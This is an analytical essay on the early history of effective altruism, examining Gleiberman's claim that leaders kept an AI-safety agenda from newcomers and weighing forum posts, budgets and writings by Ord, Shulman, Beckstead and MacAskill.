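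### Whether the movement inherited the concern

Effective altruism did not keep everything its founding communities cared about. So even if Anthis is right that the Singularity Institute's circle was one of four such communities, that circle's main concern did not necessarily become a core concern of the movement.

Felicifia's members came together over utilitarianism. "Effective Utilitarian Community" was on the shortlist of names in 2011 but was not chosen. Anthis says that many early members were die-hard utilitarians, but that far fewer of the people joining in 2022 were. MacAskill then wrote a definition meant to suit people with many different moral views. So utilitarianism became optional, though it had united one founding community and MacAskill and Ord had met on that community's forum to discuss it. LessWrong also had other favourite causes. In the 2010 discussion, one user named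 existential risk and the lack of support for extending human life as problems that a more rational public would solve. Life extension is not among Muehlhauser's four strands.

AI safety did better than either. It survived the merger as part of one of the four strands, and it had sympathisers like Beckstead inside the Oxford group, so it did not depend on Yudkowsky's circle alone. This is good evidence that AI safety was present early and was core to one of the founding communities. It was core to the whole movement only if people at GiveWell and in Oxford also treated it as central to what they were building, and neither the vote on the name nor an essay contest on another group's forum can show that they did.

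Anthis mentions a harder test, which is whether the movement could have emerged without a given group. He thinks such questions are extremely difficult to answer, and any answer is partly a guess. But both winners of the LessWrong contest sent their readers to GiveWell, which suggests that LessWrong had arguments for giving effectively and needed others to say where the money should go. Without LessWrong there would probably still have been a pledge in Oxford, a charity evaluator in America and a vote on a name. That movement would have been smaller and lacked its classic introduction, and it might have taken much longer to take an interest in AI.

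## The view that AI safety was there but kept from newcomers

Muehlhauser answered complaints of a recent pivot by pointing to the movement's early interest in the far future. Gleiberman agrees that the interest was early, but thinks this gives people more reason to complain. In an April 2023 discussion paper from the University of Antwerp, where she was a doctoral student, she argues that effective altruism's founders and leaders put AI and existential risk first from the beginning. She says they discussed these subjects among themselves while talking to the public and new recruits about poverty.

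On Gleiberman's account, Bouchard spent years in the part of the movement meant for newcomers and then saw the leaders become more open about their priorities in about 2016 and 2017, rather than seeing one movement turn into another. Gleiberman therefore agrees with the movement's defenders about how early AI safety was a concern, but disagrees with them about how candid the leaders were about it.

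In her abstract, Gleiberman calls the AI agenda "hidden in plain sight", and her evidence comes from material that people had posted publicly online. Her quotations are therefore easy to check, but "hidden" is a strong word for an agenda documented in public posts.

Her argument needs two things to be true: that the leaders put AI first, and that they let newcomers think otherwise.

Gleiberman calls the leaders' agenda "transhumanist". Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and she also counts space settlement and uploading minds to computers as part of it. The label fits some early members well. But many people who fear AI don't share the enthusiasm for these technologies that the label ties to AI safety, and some of that agenda, such as life extension, didn't remain a main cause.

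### Four years of reading, no interviews

Gleiberman spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online without joining in, which ethnographers call non-participant observation. She collected over 12,000 texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. Most of the rest came from the websites of more than 233 organisations and the sites and blogs of about 90 leaders and influential members. She read the texts for recurring themes, used web archives to see how organisations had changed or deleted their pages, and traced grants from funders to recipients.

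She did not open forum accounts, enter private channels or interview members. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises members to consult it before they give interviews, so she expected people to be less candid with her than with one another. Her choice seems reasonable, because what someone wrote to a friend in 2011 is probably better evidence of what they thought then than what they would tell a researcher in 2022, with the movement's reputation at stake.

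Intent is still hard to establish with this method, because public posts show what people recommended to each other but not what the Centre's staff decided in meetings, whether anyone followed a piece of forum advice, or what a student organiser told people at a first meeting. Gleiberman also gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, and to posts about outreach and how to talk about effective altruism. People discussing outreach will discuss what to leave out, so a search like this would probably find strategic talk in any movement. She doesn't count how many of the 4,836 texts favour keeping quiet about AI and how many favour bringing it up, so readers can follow her links to check a quotation but can't tell how typical it is.

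She has "no doubt" that everyone working under the movement's name sincerely believes they are doing good, including those who put the far future first. But she objects to how they recruited other people.

### Two readings of the same words

In Gleiberman's account, speakers use phrases such as "doing good" and "helping others", which nearly everyone approves of and which don't say who gets the help. She calls these phrases "glittering generalities", a term from a 1939 study of propaganda. When a speaker uses one and gives bed nets as the example, a newcomer concludes that the movement is about poverty, while a committed member thinks of human extinction.

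The newcomer also accepts general principles, such as distrusting one's first intuitions about which charity is best. When someone later applies the same principles to the far future, the newcomer finds it hard to object, having already agreed to them. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge". If the newcomer complains, the other person can reply that nobody promised to work on poverty, only to do as much good as possible.

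She sets the two readings side by side in a table. In shortened form, it runs:

| Phrase | What newcomers understand | What core members mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doing good | Helping poor and vulnerable people directly | Helping future people by supporting members who are trying to save the world |
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they are born | People matter equally whenever they are born |
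| The most pressing problems | Poverty, cheaply preventable disease, factory farming | Unsafe AI, unsafe biotechnology, technological stagnation |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and other measured results | Expected-value calculations that start from personal estimates |
| The most effective charities | Those GiveWell recommends | Organisations such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |

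One reader of the paper objected that this ambiguity is inherent in effective altruism. Suppose two people want to do as much good as they can with limited resources. One thinks nobody can reliably influence the far future and gives to a GiveWell charity. The other thinks people can influence it and that it matters more than anything else, and works on AI safety. Both can honestly describe what they are doing in the same words.

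This objection makes the table much weaker evidence. The two columns show that the phrases can be read in two ways, which would be true whether or not anyone had planned it. But the objection doesn't explain why newcomers so often got the examples from the first column.

The row about evidence is the most awkward for the movement. Someone who gave because of randomised trials could fairly feel that the standard had changed when they were asked to trust a guess about AI. Gleiberman thinks leaders have rewritten this part of their history, and quotes Karnofsky telling GiveWell's board that he had never believed evidence was the only way to do the most good. He also said there had been reasons for starting with proven programmes. But he said this in January 2013, which is early for leaders to be rewriting history, and GiveWell put the recording on its own website. It had also announced GiveWell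 Labs, its project for exploring less proven kinds of giving, on its blog in September 2011. Donors who only looked at the list of top charities could easily have missed this, but GiveWell wasn't keeping it secret.

### The funnel

Gleiberman's explanation for the choice of examples is the "funnel", a model that the Centre for Effective Altruism borrowed from marketing. Many people enter at the wide top when they first hear of the movement, and a few come out at the bottom deeply committed. The Centre described the model in 2018. In 2019 it set out the levels of involvement as a series of circles:

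- The *audience* is the part of the general public that takes an interest in the movement's more mainstream ideas.
- *Followers* understand the basic principles.
- *Participants* use the movement's research to decide where to give, and many have taken the Giving What We Can pledge.
- *Contributors* go to conferences, take internships or run local groups.
- The *core* has an expert understanding of the ideas and usually builds a career on them.
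- The *leadership* runs the main organisations or leads the intellectual work.

The Centre called people's loss of interest along the way "leakage". In 2018 it was concentrating on turning contributors into core members.

None of these definitions, as Gleiberman reports them, mentions AI. A political party could draw much the same diagram of its voters, members and staff. Gleiberman adds the causes herself, with poverty at the top and AI at the bottom. The movement's own 2017 survey gives her some support, since Peter Hurford and Tee Barnett also placed poverty at the top of the funnel and AI towards the bottom. But they were describing a pattern in people's answers, not a recruitment plan, and they suggested that AI became more appealing as people learned more about it.

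The dates are a bigger difficulty. Gleiberman uses the funnel to explain the publicity of roughly 2013 to 2016, including MacAskill's columns for the news site Quartz, his book, and Singer's talk and book. In her view, this publicity was meant to build a large base of poverty donors who would give the movement credibility and from whom leaders could pick likely recruits. A document from 2018 can't show why someone wrote a column in 2013, though an organisation can follow a strategy for years before writing it down. For evidence of those earlier motives, she has to rely mostly on forum posts.

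There is also evidence that the Centre disliked some of what this publicity had achieved. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked on community building there, warned that mass media stripped the movement's ideas of their nuance. People were coming away thinking that effective altruism meant earning money and giving it to GiveWell's charities. Vaughan proposed reaching fewer people and talking to them in person, where they were more likely to get the whole picture. If the publicity was meant as bait, it had worked, so this would be a strange complaint. Gleiberman instead interprets the proposal as a decision to recruit people who already leaned towards the core ideas.

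She could be right, but her theory fits almost any evidence. She can explain leaders' talk about poverty as a way to attract recruits, and their talk about AI as a change in communication strategy. She calls members who know the movement only as a project for effective giving "grassroots effective altruists" and places them at the edge of the movement. She does allow that some deeply involved members still put poverty or animals first. Without that exception, it would be nearly true by definition that the core cared about AI.

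### The "bait-and-switch" version

Critics were writing about the movement's public relations before Gleiberman's paper. Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* (2022) described marketing and brand management as crucial to MacAskill and the longtermists. By then, though, MacAskill was openly promoting longtermism on a book tour.

The best-known popular version of the concealment charge is *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a Techdirt article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. It appeared after a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Weiss-Blatt calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" and says its founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. The article relies heavily on Gleiberman's research and repeats many quotations from her paper, so it adds little independent support for her findings.

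Weiss-Blatt also claims more than those quotations can support. Showing a plan from day one would require evidence that the founders discussed one when they set up Giving What We Can in 2009, or at least by the time they launched the Centre in February 2012. The article's quotations start in 2011, with one pseudonymous leader's advice to a high-school student, and run to about 2021. They come from people in very different positions, including bloggers, a MIRI employee and an anonymous former worker at an effective altruist organisation, and several of these people are complaining about the practice.

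In one place, the Techdirt article changes what a founder said. In 2012, MacAskill wrote that *if* one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, then reducing it matters far more than relieving poverty. The article includes this condition when it first quotes him but drops it in the conclusion, which makes the remark read as an admission that he held this view himself.

"Bait-and-switch" is a retail term for advertising a cheap item to sell the customer something else. People who came to effective altruism to fund bed nets could do so, and GiveWell kept recommending them. Neither Gleiberman nor Techdirt shows that anyone spent money given for nets on AI. The phrase fits people's careers and loyalties better than their donations, because in those areas the movement often tried to interest them in something other than what they had come for.

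### What members say happened to them

Some members came for one cause, ended up with another, and don't mind. Gleiberman quotes one, Jeremy, who joined for GiveWell's top charities and took several years to accept the case for longtermism. Jeremy "never felt duped" and thought that cause neutrality naturally leads people to explore stranger ideas. Mindermann wrote on Felicifia in 2013 about starting out caring about global poverty and coming to see, through the community, that animals and existential risk were important. Garth wrote in 2022 that causes such as poverty had worked as an "on-ramp" for many people.

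Others felt uneasy:

- Jan Kulveit joined in 2016 and went to a conference in Oxford to find out what the movement's leading thinkers believed. Most of them seemed to put the far future first. Kulveit found their reasoning sound but was uneasy that the material for outsiders was so different, and compared this, "with some exaggeration", to a conspiracy or a church.
- An anonymous former worker at one of the movement's organisations wrote in 2017 of hearing people say, with a wink, that poverty was just a way to get people in the door. The writer found this disturbing.
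- Sam Hilton, who had organised effective altruists locally, reported in 2020 that people suspected the movement of only pretending to be open to their ideas. In a line that Techdirt includes, Hilton also remembered feeling that a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push AI.

It is hard to say how common either experience was. People who were persuaded are more likely to still be on the forum to say they were treated fairly, and people who left in disgust mostly don't post there. People can also be misled without feeling misled. Kulveit's account is perhaps the most useful, because he agreed with the core about the far future and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

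Jonas Vollmer, who was involved with the fundraising organisation Raising for Effective Giving, made the frankest remark about money. Asked about the organisation in 2018, Vollmer replied that it prioritised causes to do with the long-term future, and that it was "just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". So the people running an organisation could promote one cause while believing another mattered more. Gleiberman treats this as an admission of the general strategy, but it concerns one group that grew out of the Swiss and German part of the movement, several years after the movement's founding. Donors who gave to a poverty charity also weren't cheated if the charity got the money. The remark is still embarrassing, because the movement tells donors not to choose a cause by its appeal.

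### More innocent explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that people teach the easy example first. Bed nets make it obvious that one charity can do much more good than another, because people can count the nets and estimate the lives saved. Yudkowsky gave a general reason for teaching this way in 2007, when he wrote that an argument has to start from what the audience already accepts, or the speaker will sound crazy.

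Gleiberman replies that a chain of small steps can lead people to a conclusion very far from where they started without their stopping to compare it with reality. In her example, someone begins by agreeing that it is good to help others and ends up believing they should become an investment banker to pay for personal assistants for students of AI, so that humanity will colonise the galaxy. This is a fair worry about long arguments, but it would apply just as much if the speaker had announced the conclusion at the start, so it isn't evidence that anyone hid the conclusion.

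The teaching explanation works well for a talk or introductory article by someone who gives to poverty charities. It works less well when the author gives only to other causes. Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the movement, complained in 2017 that a lot of introductory material used poverty examples even when its authors gave only to MIRI. Such authors leave out where their own money goes, which readers would want to know.

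A different explanation is that members compared causes and changed their minds, in keeping with cause neutrality. In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, had the impression that more people moved from poverty to the far future than the other way. Good arguments would produce that pattern, but so would social pressure. Austin Chen, a member writing in 2020, described feeling both. The case for longtermism seemed well argued, and nearly all the smart people in the movement whom Chen trusted accepted it, so Chen felt "a vague obligation to join in too". Nobody had deceived Chen, but ideally people would compare causes without feeling that obligation.

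Leaders may also have been unsure themselves. While promoting his book in 2022, MacAskill wrote that the idea of helping unknown future people had not moved him at first, and that he had tried to make the case that would have convinced him ten years earlier. If his account is right, he wasn't hiding a settled view in 2012. Gleiberman, however, points to posts from 2010 to 2012 in which MacAskill treated existential risk as a serious cause. Both could be accurate, because someone can find an argument impressive and repeat it to friends years before changing their own plans. Still, MacAskill's account deserves somewhat less weight because a story of slow conversion helps promote a book meant to convert readers.

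### Telling concealment from simplification

In *Esoteric Altruism* (2023), the philosopher Jeff Sebo asks whether effective altruism has to hide its aims to achieve them. He thinks ordinary discretion is common and appropriate, but systematic deception is risky. A group that relies on deception has to maintain it, accept slower growth and hope that nobody leaks the truth. Early effective altruists don't look much like such a group, since they argued about their public image on forums that anyone could read.

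But Sebo's defence of discretion doesn't quite cover them either. He is mainly thinking of ideas and information that could do harm if spread carelessly, such as facts about biosecurity. Leaving AI out of an introduction because it sounds weird protects the movement's reputation rather than the public. A closer match is his example of an astronomy club that calls itself the string theory club because string theory underlies astronomy. Nobody has lied, but people who joined might well feel misled.

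Several kinds of evidence would help to tell concealment from simplification, and some of them exist.

If the people running outreach had told others to leave AI out because it would put newcomers off, that would be direct evidence of concealment. The closest thing is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia, in which a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can approved of the careers group talking publicly about lives saved while "hardcore members" heard about existential risk. This was one influential person's approval, not an organisation's decision, but it is hard to read as merely simplifying the message. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did not run the movement's outreach, also wrote in 2015 that supporters of AI charities should be "kind of quiet" about the subject in public.

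Leaders who were hiding a concern about AI would have had to lie when asked about it directly. Gleiberman quotes nobody who was asked about AI and denied caring about it. Beckstead and Wage had also published the 2013 essay about extinction under their own names, with Singer as co-author.

*Private giving that contradicted public advice.* Brennan's complaint describes exactly this, but names nobody. Donation records could test it for particular authors.

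Kulveit remembered that in 2016 the movement's public material mentioned AI and the far future, but in "much less prominent places". Archived web pages can show whether that was generally true.

After people complained, EA Hub, a site with resources for local groups, warned organisers in 2019 that mentioning only one or two uncontroversial causes might mislead people and could feel like a bait and switch. It advised them to mention a wide range of causes, even if they spent more time on one. Anyone trying to hide causes from newcomers would have advised the opposite. Gleiberman sees this as an attempt to manage the perception of a bait and switch, but the advice would also have made an actual bait and switch less likely. It does show that by 2019 organisers thought the problem was real enough to need a warning.

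Much of this evidence points to something between lying and simplifying. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, a post on the EA Forum, criticises this practice in people who think the truth lies outside the Overton window, the range of views the public is prepared to take seriously, and so say something weaker, hoping to make the stronger claim acceptable later. People who do this need not say anything false, but they do intend to mislead listeners about what they believe. At least a few influential people recommended doing roughly this with AI. In 2017 Brennan gave the opposite advice, that effective altruists should simply name the cause they think best.

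Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and helped manage a fund for long-term causes, said in 2021 that his main reason for not wanting effective altruism to focus entirely on longtermism was that doing so would partly break "implicit promises" the community had made to the outside world. Gleiberman and Techdirt both present this as a wish to preserve the movement's public image, but Habryka was talking about promises, which people can have a duty to keep whether or not breaking them would look bad. His remark still supports the critics, because it shows that someone who would otherwise have dropped nearly everything except the far future thought outsiders had been given good reason to expect the movement to do more.

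## What the founders and early figures wrote about AI and extinction

Habryka made his remark about promises in 2021, when the movement's leaders were already discussing AI in public. Gleiberman claims that they put AI first from the beginning, so she needs much older evidence. She lists what the early figures were writing and doing up to 2013, mixing very different kinds of documents.

Besides Ord and MacAskill, her list includes Nick Beckstead, who helped start Giving What We Can's first American chapter at Rutgers University in 2010 and launched the Centre for Effective Altruism with Ord and MacAskill in 2012. Rob Wiblin ran the Centre from 2013 to 2015. According to Ord, Jason Matheny introduced him to the health measures Ord used to compare charities. Carl Shulman founded none of the organisations but became one of the movement's most influential advisers. Brian Tomasik belongs with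 them because his 2006 essay introduced Felicifia's readers to the idea of earning money in order to donate it.

The table lists each person's main document, its likely readers, and what the writer thought should be done, because a forum post about asteroids and a donor appeal about AI are evidence of different things.

| Writer | Document | Readers | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Paper on extinction, 2006 | Visitors to a futurist website | Extinction in general | Recommends spending on it |
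| Shulman | Felicifia comment, June 2007 | Utilitarians | AI | Ranks AI as the largest existential risk |
| Ord | Introduction to Giving What We Can, by April 2009 | An Oxford audience, then Felicifia | Poverty and blindness | Mentions neither AI nor extinction |
| Wiblin | Blog posts from 2009 | Readers of his blog | AI and existential risk | Discusses them |
| Tomasik | Felicifia posts, October 2011 | Utilitarians | AI | Expects danger, doubts that preventing it would reduce suffering |
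| MacAskill | LessWrong posts, November 2012 | Possible donors | Existential risk | Welcomes members' interest in it |
| Beckstead | Doctoral thesis, 2013 | Philosophers | The far future | Argues that it matters most |
| Beckstead, Singer and Wage | "Preventing human extinction", August 2013 | General readers | Extinction in general | Recommend reducing the risk |

### Ord and the paper with Bostrom

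Of the founders, Ord had the earliest ties to Bostrom. They met in 2003 and had written a paper together by 2004. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he came up with the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. The 2004 paper is Gleiberman's first example of the founders' early devotion to AI safety, existential risk and the rest of the transhumanist agenda.

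In "Status Quo Bias in Bioethics: The Case for Human Enhancement", Bostrom and Ord ask whether people object to making humans more intelligent merely because they are used to humans as they are. They propose that anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence should ask whether it would be good to lower it. If that would be bad too, they must believe that the present level happens to be about the best one, and they should explain why. Gleiberman can fairly cite the paper as evidence of transhumanism, since she counts human enhancement as part of it. But the paper is not about AI or extinction, and it shows only that Ord knew Bostrom, not that he was concerned about AI early on.

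Ord's writing about his own society is entirely about poverty. In April 2009, seven months before the society's formal launch, Sasha Cooper, under the name Arepo, reposted Ord's written introduction to it on Felicifia (Arepo 2009, *An even more ambitious pledge*). The introduction is a version of a talk Ord had been giving in Oxford, and most of it is a calculation about his own salary.

The Fred Hollows Foundation claimed it could cure someone of cataract blindness for £10. Ord went through all its annual reports, adjusted the sums for inflation, and found it had received about £24 million by the time it cured its millionth patient, which made £24 a person a cautious estimate. He expected to earn an average of £40,000 a year and thought he could live happily on about £10,000, which left roughly £29,000 to give away after tax. Over 35 years that came to £1,015,000, or about 42,000 people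 cured of blindness. He then pointed out that some health programmes did thousands of times more good than others. A year of healthy life cost $23,000 through hepatitis B vaccination and $4 through a second opportunity for a measles vaccine.

Gleiberman could answer that she would expect a recruitment talk to mention only poverty. But Ord was also announcing that he and his wife would each give away everything above about £10,000 a year, which would be an extremely expensive way to maintain a pretense. He was working at an institute that studied extinction, so he must have known the arguments well. It seems most likely that he took both concerns seriously and built his society around poverty.

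### Matheny, Shulman and Wiblin

Matheny was comparing charities and writing about extinction at the same time. His 2006 paper on reducing the risk of extinction appeared on a website called Accelerating Future. According to Gleiberman, he was already presenting reducing extinction risk as the most cost-effective way for donors to save lives. Matheny was therefore applying charity evaluators' cost-effectiveness calculations to human extinction before GiveWell existed, but the case he worked out in detail was asteroids, not AI. Astronomers can estimate both the danger from asteroids and the cost of looking for them.

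Shulman was much more direct. On 4 June 2007, in a Felicifia discussion of existential risks, he wrote that he had spent years studying them and had concluded that "the risk of an artificial intelligence with inadequately specified goals dominates". He expected AI to become easier to build as computers and neuroscience improved. He thought it might destroy everything of value in the part of the universe that humanity could ever reach, unless its programmers solved very hard problems in both philosophy and computer science. He added that he was working on the problem himself.

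This is the clearest early statement about AI by anyone who later had influence in the movement. Shulman named AI, ranked it above the other risks and was acting on that ranking. He wrote it on the same site where Ord informally launched Giving What We Can that year, before the movement had a name.

It is harder to say how much Shulman's view mattered to the people building the organisations. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists years of writing for LessWrong and for Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, but only a short spell at 80,000 Hours, from November 2011 to February 2012. However, this was just after 80,000 Hours' full launch, and he later became one of its research advisers. The Oxford group had therefore given a platform to someone whose views on AI were already public.

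Wiblin also took an early interest in AI risk. Gleiberman traces his blogging about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work on AI and existential risk to 2009, four years before he took charge of the Centre, and in 2012 he joined Shulman as a writer on Overcoming Bias. Blogging about an idea is weaker evidence than ranking it first, as Shulman did. But the Centre is unlikely to have considered an interest in AI disreputable, since it chose a director who had written about the subject under his own name.

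### The calculation on Felicifia

In September 2011, a month after the Oxford organisers decided to create the Centre, David Denkenberger posted a spreadsheet on Felicifia comparing the main threats to humanity with poverty, climate change and the loss of species (Recumbent, 2011, *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*). Denkenberger, who posted as Recumbent, was an engineer who had spent much of his free time for seven years looking for the most important cause. He started with climate change, then decided that work on global poverty did about a hundred times as much good for people per dollar. More recently he had become interested in existential risk.

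There are no records of past AI disasters from which to estimate the value of preventing one, so Recumbent used a rule of thumb that the good done by an extra dollar rises with the damage a problem is expected to cause and falls with the effort already going into it. He let users take the square root of existing effort to weaken its effect, and found that this changed the results by only a couple of orders of magnitude.

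Nearly everything then depended on how many minds the future might contain. His assumptions, which he considered cautious, were roughly these:

- There is a 1% chance of a "negative singularity", in which AI goes disastrously wrong.
- There is a 1% chance that minds will come to run on computers, where the same energy could support about 10^16 times as many of them.
- There is a 10% chance that civilisation will build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star.

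He used these odds to estimate the expected number of future minds at 10^30 or more, without counting any settlement of the galaxy. One per cent of that is 10^28, which is over a billion billion times the number of people alive in 2011, so no charity that helps living people could compete. Recumbent concluded that preventing an AI disaster was about 10^20 times as cost-effective as other causes, except for preventing physics experiments from destroying the world and stopping an asteroid big enough to cause extinction.

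He made a separate version for economists, who usually give future benefits less weight. He subtracted 3% growth from a 5% return on investment to get a discount rate of 2% a year. This mattered less than one might expect because he thought the most important risks would come within the century. He also admitted that, taken literally, the results implied spending more than the whole economy on these problems, but said that each extra dollar would do less good as spending increased.

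Other posters raised better objections. A user called rehoot thought many of the probabilities looked arbitrary and suggested giving high, medium and low estimates, with sources. Recumbent liked the idea but said that many people thought these events impossible, so the low estimate would be zero, "which I don't think is very helpful". If one person puts the chance at zero and another at 1%, the average is 0.5%, and the cause still comes out ahead by about twenty orders of magnitude. A sceptic's doubts therefore barely change the result, which is either a great strength of this reasoning or a good reason to distrust it.

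rehoot also questioned the supposed benefits of a good outcome. A brilliant machine could hand out free blueprints, but people would still have to mine the ore and pay for the factories. Recumbent replied with a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI orders custom proteins from a laboratory by email and uses them to build tiny machines that copy themselves. If such machines doubled in number every hour, Recumbent calculated, they could cover much of the earth in about four days. The reply deals with the ore and the factories, but only by adding another technology that nobody had built.

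Jesper Östman, who had already argued on the forum for reducing existential risk, objected on behalf of negative utilitarians, who care most about reducing suffering. He thought that even if they had reason to prevent extinction, it didn't follow that they should prioritize it over making sure an advanced future was free of suffering.

Tomasik leaned towards that moral view and took it much further. He guessed that humanity had perhaps a 25% chance of not destroying itself, and he put the chance of a "paperclipper" at about 15%, meaning an AI that turns everything it can reach into something pointless, such as paperclips, because that is the goal it was given. By those numbers he was far more pessimistic about AI than Recumbent was. But he doubted that human survival was good on balance, because people might create vast numbers of suffering animals and simulated minds, whereas a paperclipper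 probably wouldn't need to create minds. He said that he wouldn't actively support human extinction, but he thought a paperclipper might plausibly be good for wild animals overall. So early interest in AI did not always mean wanting to do what AI safety researchers now do.

Tomasik also doubted that the Singularity Institute would build a safe AI itself. He thought the institute was more likely to have an effect by drawing attention to the subject, which would lead to more research and eventually to political influence.

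The thread clearly shows that AI safety concerned some people in 2011. They named AI as a risk, estimated its probability and argued about which charity to support because of it. But none of the main posters was running one of the Oxford organisations, so the thread provides little evidence about the founders' plans. Even Recumbent, who had known about the danger from AI for about eleven years, had spent most of that time on other problems because they seemed easier to make progress on.

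In another Felicifia post, *Why people give to developing-world charities*, the writer grants that it is easier to raise money for health in poor countries than for existential risk, and sees some merit in promoting the more palatable cause first. But the writer thinks "our own money" should still go wherever it does the most good. Someone following this advice would promote bed nets and donate elsewhere, the practice Brennan later complained about.

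### Beckstead's argument about the far future

The case that a founder was committed early to preventing extinction is strongest for Beckstead. In June 2010 he was discussing existential risk in the comments on a GiveWell blog post about the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. In 2011 he won a Future of Humanity Institute competition with part of his unfinished thesis. In the same period he told journalists about his giving to the world's poor, a contrast that Gleiberman emphasizes. It is less damning than she suggests, because the journalists were asking about a pledge to fight poverty that he had in fact taken. Still, their readers would not have learned what he was working on.

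He finished the thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in 2013. The main line of argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A benefit matters just as much whether it comes now or in a million years. People may discount future benefits because they are uncertain, or because future people will be richer, but not simply because they are in the future.
2. Civilisation might last for an extremely long time, so nearly all the good and bad that could ever happen lies far ahead.
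3. Some things done now could permanently change the general course that civilisation takes. Causing or preventing extinction is the plainest example.
4. The expected good that anyone does therefore depends almost entirely on how they affect that course.

An economist who debated this with Beckstead online in 2013 disputed the first step, which also divides donors to malaria charities from donors to the far future. The economist cared more about real children who were sick or underfed now than about hypothetical future children, who would probably be much richer. Beckstead agreed that people should allow for future wealth, but denied that a constant yearly discount could be right over millions of years, because physical limits make it hard for growth to continue that long.

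Beckstead (2013) also concedes in the abstract of his thesis that arguments of this kind can let a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else, and that the ways of avoiding this result conflict with principles that seem very obvious. He says he has no solution to the paradox. He advises people to go on using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", since nobody knows of a consistent set that does better. This caveat is relevant to Recumbent's spreadsheet.

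Prioritising AI safety also requires believing that very capable AI could arrive soon enough for present work to affect it, that it would be dangerous without such work, and that the work would do more good than anything else that shapes the long run. Beckstead did not rush to any of these conclusions. In May 2013 he argued that people persuaded by Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste should try to improve every feature of the future that depends on choices made now, rather than simply minimise existential risk. In July, at the Centre's weekend retreat, he gave a talk on whether it was better to prepare for particular challenges or to make humanity better at coping with whatever came.

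That November, Beckstead and Shulman listed five causes that looked promising to someone who puts the long run first: easier migration, the growth of effective altruism, better forecasting, global catastrophic risks, and research into how to make science more reliable. AI was only one of the global catastrophic risks. When a reader asked why they thought AI could arrive soon enough to matter, the reply cited surveys of AI researchers, whose median guess was well within the century, and a poll at an Oxford conference. Those polled at the conference thought AI was more likely than nuclear war or engineered pandemics to wipe out humanity, but less likely to kill a billion people. Another reader answered that the path to AI was too unpredictable to justify any action yet.

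Shulman and Beckstead seem to have shared a framework in which AI was a strong candidate, and were probably still arguing about what to do with it. Shulman had ranked AI first among existential risks in 2007 and gave no sign of having changed his mind, so this would be a strange list for him to help write if AI had been the hidden purpose of effective altruism.

Beckstead's August 2013 essay with Singer and Wage, "Preventing human extinction", presented the same framework to readers with no background in philosophy. Its main point goes back to Parfit, who compared a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. The difference in deaths is fairly small, but civilisation might recover after the first war, while the second would leave no future at all. Beckstead, Singer and Wage used this to argue that anyone trying to do good over the very long run should care about reducing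 the risk of extinction, and their argument did not depend on AI.

The thesis and the essay are good evidence that one of the Centre's founders treated the far future as central by 2013, but only indirect evidence about AI. Several others in this history knew the thesis well, because Beckstead thanks Ord, Shulman, Wage, Holly Morgan and Jonah Sinick for their comments on it.

### MacAskill in 2012 and in 2022

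MacAskill is hard to classify because what he wrote in 2012 seems to conflict with what he later said about himself. In June 2012, in a Felicifia thread about donating to the Centre, he wrote that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that many were then convinced by the arguments for reducing existential risk. That November he made a similar appeal to LessWrong users, asking them to consider giving to Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. He argued that a dollar spent persuading others to donate could raise many more. He estimated that each dollar's worth of volunteer time at Giving What We Can had already raised $8 for poverty charities and would raise another $130 in future.

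A user called Gedusa objected that most of the money these groups raised went to poverty or animals, so someone who thought existential risk mattered most might do better to give directly to that cause. MacAskill replied that 34% of the 80,000 Hours members surveyed intended to give to existential risk mitigation. He also said it seemed fairly common for people who started thinking about effective altruism to end up ranking existential risk as the most important cause, or one of the most important. He expected a dollar given to 80,000 Hours to produce well over a dollar's worth of good "even for existential risk mitigation alone".

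Gedusa also worried that people saved from poverty would eat more meat and cause more animal suffering. MacAskill wrote, in a further reply that is evidently his, that this had once troubled him deeply. He had since decided that nearly all the benefit of saving a life in a poor country came from its long-run effects. The person saved would speed up technological progress very slightly, and the gain would be felt at the end of civilisation, when far more was at stake. He took the argument from Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste. By late 2012, he seems to have been willing to judge even saving someone from malaria mainly by its effect on the far future.

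His plans for the organisations looked quite different. On 20 November he answered donors' questions in *Responses to questions on donating to 80k, GWWC, EAA and LYCS* (2012), posted under the name wdmacaskill. The Centre then contained four groups. Their basic budgets, running from spring 2012 to the end of 2013, came to about £287,000:

- 80,000 Hours, which was open to any promising cause, had about £119,000.
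- Giving What We Can, which worked on poverty, had about £87,000.
- The Life You Can Save, also a poverty group, had about £48,000.
- Effective Animal Activism had about £33,000.

None of the four groups was devoted to existential risk. MacAskill thought it "not unlikely" that the Centre would eventually create such a group if there was demand. He also suggested that if donors gave the Centre more than it could use, it should pass the surplus on to other causes, including existential risk, in proportion to what those donors would otherwise have supported. These plans suggest that the Centre had not secretly settled on one cause. But its three trustees, MacAskill, Beckstead and Ord, all knew the arguments about extinction well, and two of them had close ties to Bostrom's institute. The trustees would review the groups' progress alongside a separate committee of supporters.

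In 2022, while promoting his book on longtermism, MacAskill wrote in the *New York Times* that he had taken a long time to come around to the idea. He also wrote on Twitter that he hadn't always believed these things and had put his energy into "more visceral problems" for much of his life, giving his 2015 book *Doing Good Better* as an example.

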